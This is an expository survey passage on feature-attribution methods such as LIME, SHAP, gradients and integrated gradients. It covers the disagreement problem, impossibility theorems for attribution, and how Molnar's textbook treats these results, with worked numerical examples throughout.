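Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used a version of the COMPAS data with 4,937 defendants and seven features, the German Credit data with 20 features, news sentences sorted into four topics, and ImageNet photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on each of the two tabular datasets, and used one neural network for the text and another for the photographs. To keep random variation small, they either drew samples until the scores settled or drew far more samples than earlier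 work recommended.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. This count is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether those pairs were negatively correlated on average or how many defendants were involved.

The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in each pair disagreed with those in the other.

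With $k=5$ on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Random rankings produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence about the methods. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. Random rankings nearly reach 0.75 on feature agreement, but reaching it on rank agreement requires two lists to match in at least four of five positions.

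Disagreement was greater on the news sentences, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement over more than 90% of the top features. But this measure counts a word that one method ranks third and the other ranks fourth as a disagreement, even though both rank it highly. The study used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, so random rankings would give a rank agreement of about 0.02. Disagreement was slightly smaller under more lenient measures.

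On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may matter, but the two comparisons also use different methods, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on tabular data.

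They also found that methods disagreed as much or more on the neural network as on logistic regression. They suggest that complex models make the true explanation harder to find, so different methods produce "differently false explanations". This assumes that there is one true explanation. The model in the two-feature example is very simple, and the rankings are still exact opposites.

### What people did about it

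For the second part of the study, 25 participants, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Each saw five pairs. Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers, but this does not measure how common disagreement is, because Krishna and colleagues had picked cases with high disagreement. (An appendix describes the cases as those that maximised the rank correlation, which would be the cases with the most agreement. This is presumably a slip.)

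When participants saw a conflict, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it and gradient times input in 7.0%. To explain their choices, 33% referred to a method's theory or the date of its paper, 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Newer papers are not necessarily right, and intuition is a poor guide when checking a model for unexpected behavior, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong.

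Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they resolve such conflicts at work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven relied on personal preferences or rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure of fidelity to the model. The first two groups make up 86% of the 14 who answered this question and 48% of all 25 participants, but the paper's introduction reports the 86% as a share of all participants.

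One participant who answered "it depends" gave the best reason in the study, writing that the choice depended on whether one wanted to compare the case with some baseline or to understand "the immediate local behavior" of the model. The same distinction separates the pair 1 and 5 from the pair 10 and 1.

### Disagreement without error

If two explanation methods are meant to measure the same thing and their scores conflict, at least one is wrong. But methods are often meant to measure different things, and then conflicting scores are not evidence of an error.

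An interviewee described a loan denial in which one explanation counted bankruptcy towards denial and another counted it against denial. The interviewee called this "a clear disagreement," but both explanations could be right. In the two-feature model, $x_1$ has a gradient of $+10$ but a SHAP score of $-2$ relative to the average input, because its value is below average. Similarly, bankruptcies may raise the risk of denial, while having fewer of them than average lowers this applicant's risk.

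Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, developed this reply into a general account. Han and Lakkaraju had also worked on the disagreement study, which came out four months earlier. They showed that eight popular methods all approximate the model $f$ near an input $x_0$ with a simple model $g$, chosen to solve

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)\big],$$

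where $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the disturbed inputs. The methods differ in the disturbance, which defines the neighbourhood, and in the loss.

| Methods | Disturbance | What $g$ has to match | Scores for $10x_1+x_2$ at $(0.1,5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Add small random noise to each feature | Slopes | 10 and 1 |
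| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a random number up to 1 | Slopes | 1 and 5 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion (removing one feature at a time) | Switch features on and off | Outputs | 1 and 5 |

The eighth method, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that adds noise as SmoothGrad does, and it gives scores of 10 and 1 here. These groups match the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. Both sets of scores fit the linear model perfectly, one in terms of the switches and the other in terms of the feature values.

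Disagreement over a nonlinear model can be more fundamental. Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error the best simple model makes on any possible input. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d$. Take $f(x)=|x|$ between −1 and 1, with straight lines as the simple models. The best line is flat at 0.5 and its largest error is 0.5, so $d=0.5$. An explanation of the prediction at $x=0.5$ fitted only to nearby points is the line $g(x)=x$, which is exact there but wrong by 2 at $x=-1$.

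The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, because it follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. If no line fits the whole curve, every line is wrong on some part of it. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-feature model, where a linear fit is perfect and $d=0$. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may also be one that no user cares about. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can say which method is best without first specifying a neighbourhood.

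Han and colleagues illustrated this by testing explanations of a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since altering unimportant features should have little effect. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A test of this kind favours whichever method disturbs the input in the same way as the test, so it cannot compare methods neutrally. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, a comparison on tabular data, found that metrics meant to measure faithfulness also disagree with one another.

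Their advice on choosing a method is more debatable. They say a method should recover the model's own weights whenever the model is as simple as the explanation, which for continuous data favours the plain gradient and related methods. In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, these methods suit someone deciding where to invest the next dollar but not someone asking where the existing capital came from, so following the principle means choosing the first question in advance.

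The account also leaves out Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which do not approximate a model in this sense. So an analyst can't assume that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient disagree because they address two legitimate questions. If a method produces almost the same picture for a random network as for a trained one, it is hard to name a question about the trained network that the picture could help answer.

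Saying that two methods "answer different questions" can become an excuse for any result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats disagreement as informative only when two methods share a value function (the rule for predicting with some features absent), a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. A comparison of the plain gradient with Kernel SHAP does not meet this condition. If integrated gradients ranked features differently on repeated runs with the same settings, that would reveal a real instability. But under this standard, hardly any comparison between two different methods could count against either. The "different questions" explanation can be trusted only if someone can state the question in advance and check the answer, as in the linear model or in a network with a planted trigger.

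Disagreement between correct explanation methods is harmless when readers know which question each method answers. But charts of scores rarely include that information, and most participants in the 2022 study chose between methods by habit or intuition rather than by the question each one answers.

### Agreement without correctness

A feature may still seem safe to report when several methods rank it highly. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, takes this view, treating agreement between TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as "a practical indicator of explanation robustness". It reports that the three methods show similar patterns for loan duration and credit amount in the German Credit data.

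Agreement among LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both compute Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights. All three depend on how the model treats altered or missing features. An unrealistic input that distorts one method's attributions may well distort the others', and some of the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME.

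Han and colleagues give a case in which whole families of methods miss the same behavior. The model $f(x)=\sin(\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$ outputs 0 at the point $(1,1)$, and still outputs 0 if either feature or both are set to zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion use only these four outputs, so they give both features a score of 0. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 does the same, because each sine term has the same value at the baseline as at the input. Yet the model's slopes at $(1,1)$ are $-\pi$ and $2\pi$, so a small change in $x_2$ moves the output by more than six times as much. The zeros are correct as a comparison with the baseline, but they don't mean that the model ignores its inputs, and the agreement among the four methods makes that misreading more tempting.

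Agreement between methods can also depend on the units of measurement. If an analyst records $x_2$ in units 50 times as large, so that the value 5 becomes 0.1, the two-feature model becomes $10x_1+50u_2$. Its gradient is now 10 and 50, while gradient times input is still 1 and 5. Both methods now rank the second feature first, so the rank correlation changes from −1 to +1 even though every prediction is the same.

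*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives a similar warning about agreement across models. It applies LIME and SHAP to sets of models that predict about equally well. LIME got a perfect score on a consistency test, but the test only applies to pairs of models whose top features differ. LIME tended to pick the same top feature for every model, so the test applied to almost none of its explanations. The paper attributes the score to "absence of divergence rather than active validation". Another test checks whether explanations capture the direction of change when a feature moves, and LIME and SHAP each failed it on roughly 14% of the pairs to which it applied.

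### Attempts to find and reduce the causes

Work since 2022 has mostly tried to separate the sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from satellite radar images, extends the problem to differences in settings within a single method, such as the baseline or the way of covering part of an image. In the two-feature model, changing the baseline alone reversed the sign of the Shapley value for $x_1$.

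Random variation is harder to separate out. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared how SHAP and LIME react when an analyst replaces exact ages with age bands. The change in SHAP's score for age correlated with the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs on the same case. According to the paper, its design cannot distinguish between three possible explanations: LIME may measure something else, it may fit the stepped function differently, or noise may hide a real effect. Under either of the last two, LIME's apparent stability when ages are banded would be an artefact of how it computes its scores.

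A single explanation method with fixed settings can give different answers when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same prediction, on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% the two models shared none. When one model was a tree and the other was linear, the share with a difference rose to 87.6%. This measure is strict, since a swap between third and fourth place counts as a difference. The overlap is also well above chance, since random rankings of ten features would share none of their top three in about 29% of pairs. But on census data, sex sometimes appeared in the top three for logistic regression and not for a tree model that made the same prediction, so an audit's finding could depend on which model the company chose. The paper attributes the disagreement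 to real differences between the models, so a better explanation method would not remove it.

Two papers propose ways to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ in how they treat absent features or interactions, and searches for regions of the data where they agree. The choice of method matters less within such a region, although the agreement is open to the same doubts as any other. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that its explanations agree, and lets the developer control how much disagreement remains. This may be useful to a team that wants a model with simpler behaviour. But because training can produce the agreement, a regulator should not take it as evidence that the explanations are right.

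A textbook could state the result in two sentences. *Popular attribution methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently, and many of them measure different things. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that a method is wrong, and agreement does not show that it is right.*

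## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution, 2022–2024

An attribution method may be unable to answer a question even if the question was stated in advance. People often use attribution scores to judge how a prediction would respond if one feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general answer this question better than random guessing. The paper appeared online in December 2022 and in *PNAS* in 2024. Been Kim, one of its four authors, had also worked on the 2018 randomisation tests and the 2017 call for a more rigorous science of interpretability.

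The experiments on saliency maps and biased models found failures in particular networks. An impossibility theorem applies to every method that meets its premises, including ones not yet invented, so most possible objections concern its premises.

### A rising model and a falling model with the same score

Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The Shapley value of $x$ at $x=0.5$ is the model's prediction there minus its average prediction, because a single feature can be added in only one order.

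In this example, a single feature $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and its score at $x = 0.5$ is the model's prediction there minus its average prediction. Model A returns $x$, so it predicts 0.5 and averages 0, and the feature scores 0.5. Model B returns −0.5 for $x$ below 0 and $1-x$ from 0 up. It averages −0.5 over the left half and 0.5 over the right half, so its overall average is also 0. It also predicts 0.5, so the feature has the same score. But a small increase in $x$ raises A's prediction and lowers B's, so a user who takes a positive score to mean that increasing the feature raises the prediction is right about A and wrong about B.

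Model B jumps at 0, whereas the theorem uses continuous models. To remove the jump, let the left half be a line $1+bx$ that meets the right half at 0. The average is then $0.75-b/4$, and the score is

$$0.5-\Big(0.75-\frac{b}{4}\Big)=\frac{b-1}{4}.$$

Choosing $b=4\phi+1$ produces any score $\phi$ one likes, without touching the model anywhere near 0.5.

| Model below 0 | Model from 0 up | Average | Score at 0.5 | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
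|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | Raises the prediction |
| $-0.5$ | $1-x$ | 0 | 0.5 | Lowers it |
| $1+3x$ | $1-x$ | 0 | 0.5 | Lowers it |
| $1+x$ | $1-x$ | 0.5 | 0 | Lowers it |
| $1-x$ | $1-x$ | 1 | −0.5 | Lowers it |

The bottom four models are identical for all $x \ge 0$, but their scores range from −0.5 to 0.5. The model with a score of zero is as sensitive to $x$ as the others.

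Integrated gradients has the same problem with different pairs of models. With baseline 0, its score for a single feature is $f(0.5)-f(0)$, which is 0.5 for model A and −0.5 for the continuous version of model B, so it tells these two apart. But a model that returns $4x$ up to 0.25 and $1.5-2x$ beyond also scores 0.5, like A, even though it is falling at $x=0.5$. Moving the baseline changes which models get the same score, and the user doesn't know in advance which ones to worry about.

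### The premises

Bilodeau and colleagues need five things.

- **Completeness.** The starting value here is the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** The proof needs it only for models without interactions, where each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own part of the sum.
- **Room to move.** The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. For SHAP, a single training record outside it is enough.
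- **A rich model class.** For any local behaviour that the user wants to test, the class contains models that behave that way near the input and continue as straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks qualify, because a large enough one can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly.
- **A question about behaviour near the input.** The user has two candidate answers, such as "rising" and "falling" or "flat" and "not flat", and chooses between them from the scores alone.

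They treat the last premise as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical set-up for choosing between two claims. Suppose the first claim is that the model rises near the input and the second that it falls. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of accepting the first claim, over all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of accepting the second, over all the models for which that one is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A coin flip scores one half on both, and a user who always answers "falls" scores 0 and 1, so rules that ignore the model reach a sum of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the scores can exceed this:

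$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

Both rates are guarantees about the worst model in the class, so the theorem does not exclude a rule that is right about most models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the worst case as the ordinary standard in statistics, where a test at the 5% level must have a false positive rate of at most 5% in every situation that fits the null hypothesis.

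### How the proof goes

The first step constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution score. The model depends on only one feature. By linearity, the other features don't affect that feature's score, so by completeness the score is the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. Outside the neighbourhood of the input, the model is a straight line. Changing its slope ($b$ in the one-feature example) raises or lowers the average, because the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood.

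The second step uses this construction twice, to build a rising model and a falling model with the same score. A rule based only on the score outputs "falls" with the same probability $h$ for both, so it is right about the rising model with probability $1-h$ and about the falling one with probability $h$. Specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

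Any summary of a complicated model will give the same result for some pair of different models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for feature attribution, the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user asked about. Drawing more samples for SHAP does not solve this, since the proof already assumes exact scores. Asking about several features together does not solve it either, because the result extends to groups of features.

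"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" contrasts its theorem with the "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues, under which every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, possibly one that nobody cares about. In the paper's own theorem, the failure happens around the input the user wants explained.

### Smaller model classes and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also address the worry that attribution methods fail only on contrived models. They consider a very small class of models, $ax^n-x$ at the point $x=1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution score differs in sign from the slope for at least a quarter of these models.

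The calculation leaves out the average of the baseline, so it does not hold for every baseline that the statement allows. When $n=2$ and the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, the score is $0.19a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so the signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which is true of 31% of the models. If the baseline is always 0.9, the score is $0.19a-0.1$ and the signs differ for fewer than 1%, because this baseline is so close to the input that the score nearly measures the local slope.

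The other result is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone, and three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time through 20 values, within 10% of its range on either side, and recorded the true response. Then they tried to predict two facts about that response from the attribution scores:

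- *Recourse.* Does increasing the feature give a higher average output than decreasing it? The rule answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold.
- *Spurious features.* Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of features? The rule answers yes if the size of the score exceeds a threshold.

With 40 thresholds for each rule, SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to chance in almost all experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with a baseline of minimum values, though both were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on images.

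The version of LIME in these experiments adds random noise around the input, so its good results are weak evidence about the usual version for images, which switches patches off. The image results are also harder to interpret than the tabular ones. The gradient should accurately predict the response to a small enough change in one pixel, but it didn't. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular networks were simpler. They also found that rounding hid any change in the output when the pixel changes were even smaller, so single pixels may have had too little effect for any method to detect.

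The experiments used small networks and only eight datasets. They still matter to the argument because only they involve networks produced by training, rather than networks that a mathematician can construct.

### Asking the model directly

The paper proposes that a user who wants to know how the model responds to small changes should make small changes and observe the output. In the one-feature example, model A returns 0.4 at $x=0.4$ and 0.6 at $x=0.6$, while model B returns 0.6 and 0.4, so two extra evaluations distinguish them. The experiments used the same method to establish the true response, with 20 evaluations per feature. The SHAP explanations for tabular data averaged over 100 background records and 500 feature sets, which took about 50,000 evaluations and gave much worse answers.

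Bilodeau and colleagues back the proposal with a guarantee. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and that the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The user draws $n$ random points in that range and answers "sensitive" if the output differs at any of them. A model that is flat there never triggers a false alarm, and the chance of catching a sensitive one is at least, according to the paper,

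$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, each draw has a 40% chance of success, and five draws give 92%.

The formula is slightly too optimistic because the 2 in it assumes that the change peaks well inside the range, with detectable values on both sides. If the peak lies at the edge, half of that region is out of reach, so the chance per draw falls to 20% and the user needs eleven draws to pass 90%. This hardly matters for one feature. For ten features changing together, the paper gives roughly 20,000 evaluations for 90%, and a peak in the corner raises that number about a thousandfold. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature is certain to find any such change, and it takes three evaluations for one feature and $3^{10}=59{,}049$ for ten.

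The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other querying method can avoid this in the worst case. The proposal therefore works for a question about income in a loan model or a watermark of a few pixels, but it can't explore every combination of the pixels in a photograph. It also has the problem of unrealistic inputs, since raising only one of the lender's two identical columns produces an applicant who can't exist.

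### Are real models that rich?

Neural networks as a class are rich enough for the theorem to apply. Networks trained on real data form a smaller class that nobody can yet describe, and the theorem might not apply to it.

Knowing more about the model sometimes makes the sign of a SHAP score reliable, but not always. If the model in the one-feature example is linear with slope $w$, the score is $0.5w$ and its sign gives the direction. If the user knows only that the model is monotone (it rises everywhere or falls everywhere), as many credit models have to be, a negative score doesn't show that the model is falling. For example, a model that returns $x$ up to 0.75 and adds $4(x-0.75)$ beyond that rises everywhere, but its average is 0.625, so the score at 0.5 is −0.125.

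The theorem does not formally cover random forests and other tree models, because it assumes outputs that can follow sloping lines, and tree outputs change in steps. The same problem still arises in practice, because changing the value of one distant leaf shifts the average prediction, and therefore the attribution score, without changing the model's predictions near the input.

### Do users ask that question?

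Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used SHAP or integrated gradients to decide which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer. They also cite a *Nature* study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much the treatment reduces the risk of death.

The trial example is a good warning, but it fits the theorem awkwardly because the proof needs a feature with more than a few values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference fails for a different reason. Suppose that applying either of two criteria alone lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1, while applying both leaves it unchanged. Each criterion's Shapley value is then zero, the average of −0.1 and +0.1, even though dropping either one from the pair would lower the ratio by 0.1.

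Other users want to know how a prediction came to differ from the average, and the score of 0.5 is a correct answer for both A and B. The theorem does not count against using SHAP for that purpose. But a chart of positive and negative bars tends to make people ask what would happen if they changed something, and the software that draws the chart does not stop them from using it to answer that question.

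### What escapes, and how safely

The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the one-feature example, it gives 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity correctly if the neighbourhood is small enough. But how small depends on the model, so the proof doesn't guarantee that one size works for the whole class. For example, a network can be flat within 0.001 of the input and steep beyond that. Its gradient at the input is zero, so a user who cares about changes of 0.01 would learn nothing from it.

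The theorem also does not apply when the baseline is inside the neighbourhood. Integrated gradients with baseline 0.4 gives $f(0.5)-f(0.4)$, which is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Nor does the theorem apply when a user looks at scores for many inputs, since it allows only the scores for one. SHAP values at 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.4 and 0.6 for A, and 0.6 and 0.4 for B, so plotting them against the feature shows the direction of the effect. Both approaches in effect query the model at nearby points. The SHAP plot is less reliable in a model with interactions, because records with different values of one feature usually differ in the others too.

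### Completeness against local consistency

An older impossibility result needs neither linearity nor a hypothesis test. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that, for piecewise linear models, a saliency map cannot in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same wherever the model follows the same linear formula. The plain gradient has this property.

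No saliency map can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. In its usual form, completeness requires the sum of the scores to change with the prediction. But weak dependence keeps every score fixed within a linear region, so the sum stays fixed there while the prediction changes from point to point.

Their example shows how this affects integrated gradients. The model returns $x_1+3x_2$ when neither feature exceeds 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both do. With baseline $(0,0)$, $x_1$ scores higher at $(4,4)$, 10 to 6, but $x_2$ scores higher at $(1.5,1.5)$, 3.5 to 2.5. The model returns $3x_1+x_2$ at both points, but two thirds of the path from the baseline to $(1.5,1.5)$ lies in the region where it returns $x_1+3x_2$, compared with a quarter of the path to $(4,4)$.

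Srinivas and Fleuret use this to explain some earlier disputes. Critics of the plain gradient objected that it fails to account for the output of flat functions, and Kindermans and colleagues objected that the scores from complete methods changed when the slopes did not. Each side wanted a property that the other side's methods could not have without losing their own. Srinivas and Fleuret propose scoring the network's bias terms as well as its inputs. For the flat function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the input then gets 0 and the constant at the front gets the full output of 1. This satisfies both properties, but it may not help a user who wanted to know about the input.

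### Recourse against robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven also began with people who want to change a decision in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022). The paper was posted seven months before Bilodeau and colleagues' paper. It calls an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within a user's reach would get the desired result, moving in the direction of the scores can get it too. It calls a method robust if the scores change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

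Suppose the model is $x^2$, the user can move by at most 1, and the prediction has to rise by 0.5. Moving right works when $x \ge -0.25$, and moving left works when $x \le 0.25$. The attribution score must therefore be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25. If the score is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would work.

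This argument applies to any attribution method, including the plain gradient, and to explanations that present a nearby input with a better outcome. It affects inputs near the point where the best advice changes, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues affects every input. Van Erven, a co-author, had struggled to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, and the paper includes a photo checker that requires contrast between a person and the background. For one rejected photo, the maps from LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods were all flat, although a darker background would have made the picture acceptable.

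Fokkema and colleagues would prefer to change the task, for instance by presenting a set of directions instead of one, but if forced to choose, they would keep recourse and give up robustness. Continuous advice is possible for some simple models, such as those whose accepted inputs form a convex region (one without dents or holes). Their result also affects how to interpret the attacks on saliency maps, since an explanation that gives useful advice will sometimes have to change abruptly between similar inputs.

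### Irrelevant features with high scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines importance logically, using the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features do. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant.

Their example has four features that are 0 or 1. The model returns 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. For the input $(0,0,0,0)$ it returns 0. Changing any one of the last three features flips the prediction, but changing $x_1$ does not, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet $x_1$ has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, against −0.120 for each of the others.

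Three of the 16 possible inputs return 1, and all three have $x_1=0$, so learning that $x_1=0$ doubles the chance of a 1 from 3/16 to 3/8. The score measures this shift in an average, so it is a poor guide to what keeps this particular prediction at 0. A defender of SHAP could add that the score is positive, which marks $x_1$ as pushing the output toward 1, away from the prediction of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that $x_1$ plays no part in changing the prediction either.

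Among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four Boolean features, 61.7% have at least one input for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and 1.9% have at least one for which an irrelevant feature ranks first. Counted over all pairs of function and input, the rates are 10.0% and 0.16%. Trained models do not resemble a random draw from all possible functions, so their rates may differ. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of Boolean features, but it does not show that they are common.

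Marques-Silva and Huang prove, with examples small enough to check by hand, that ranking features by Shapley value is not the same as ranking them by logical relevance. Unlike the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, theirs does not require a rich model class. Their conclusion that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed" goes too far, because the difference is a flaw only if the user needs to know which features guarantee the outcome.

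Suppressor variables are irrelevant in a different way. They have no statistical connection with the outcome, but they help the model cancel noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients give them credit. If one column records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise, the best model subtracts the second from the first. The second column earns a score because the model uses it, so the score misleads only users who treat it as a fact about the outcome.

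### Theorems of 2023–2026

Later results relax different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but they did propose querying the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a broader conjecture, that useful local explanations cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions. The result holds even when the explanations are perfectly accurate and developers are honestly debugging their own models. The paper treats informativeness as only a necessary condition for usefulness, so an informative explanation may still be of little use.

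*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) moves from one model to several. It proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is unrelated to whether scores add up. Two of the lender's models show the conflict because they agree about every applicant but use different columns. A faithful ranking puts a different column first for each model, so it isn't stable, meaning the same across equally good models. Averaging the scores over both models gives a tie, which is stable but leaves the two columns unordered.

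A computer has checked the four-line core proof, so its logic is not in doubt, but the proof doesn't show how often users need all three properties at once. In the lender's case, a tie between two columns that always agree seems a good answer.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is short even with its conditions attached: *for a flexible model and the usual baselines, the SHAP or integrated-gradients scores of one input cannot guarantee a better-than-chance answer to whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction.*

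## What new editions and new textbooks say, 2023–2026

Molnar announced the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, on 13 March 2025. By then the random-weights test, the models that hide their bias, the disagreement study and the impossibility theorem had all been public for at least two years. He added a passage on the theorem and mentioned hidden bias in two chapters, but he left out the disagreement study and kept his 2022 account of the saliency-map experiments, including its mistakes.

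### What Molnar changed

Molnar calls the edition "both a small and a big update". He added a chapter on ceteris paribus plots, which show how a single prediction changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Another new chapter covers LOFO, which removes a feature, retrains the model and measures how much the error grows. He also put tips and warnings in boxes and replaced the cervical cancer data, whose outcome he had coded backwards, with penguin measurements. His summary of the changes mentions no negative results.

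Six chapters are relevant to attribution methods: the new introductory chapters *Goals of Interpretability* and *Methods Overview*, plus *LIME*, *Shapley Values*, *SHAP* and *Saliency Maps*. The table shows where Molnar covers each result.

| Chapter of the third edition | Random-weights test | Models that hide bias | Disagreement study | Impossibility theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goals of Interpretability* | No | No | No | No |
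| *Methods Overview* | No | No | No | No |
| *LIME* | No | Two sentences | No | No |
| *Shapley Values* | No | No | No | One paragraph and a box |
| *SHAP* | No | One paragraph | No | No |
| *Saliency Maps* | One paragraph | No | No | No |

Molnar lists neither Krishna and colleagues nor Han and colleagues in the book's bibliography. He lists a 2022 comparison by Flora and colleagues that measures disagreement among explanation methods, but does not cite it in any of the six chapters.

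One possible reason for such gaps appears in *Introduction*, where he says that keeping up with everything published would be "madness" and that he covers established methods instead of the newest ones. That is a sensible rule for choosing methods but a weaker reason to leave out criticism, because Krishna and colleagues studied LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient, which were all in the book already.

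### Saliency maps and the advice to compare

In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar still relies on four critical papers, the latest from 2020. He still implies that the plain gradient failed the constant-shift test and presents the paper by Tomsett and colleagues as criticism of the random-weights test. He does not mention Yona and Greenfeld or Binder and colleagues, who did criticise it. Near the end he writes that "we have to wait a little bit for more research". By 2025 much of that research existed. Hedström and colleagues had revised the random-weights test, and Casper and colleagues had planted triggers in networks to see which methods could find them.

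Molnar's book still does not define Guided Backpropagation, the method that failed most clearly, though its description of DeconvNet accidentally comes close. The formula for DeconvNet passes a signal back through a unit whenever the signal is positive. The text below the formula adds that DeconvNet also blocks the signal at units that were off in the forward pass. Applying both conditions gives Guided Backpropagation.

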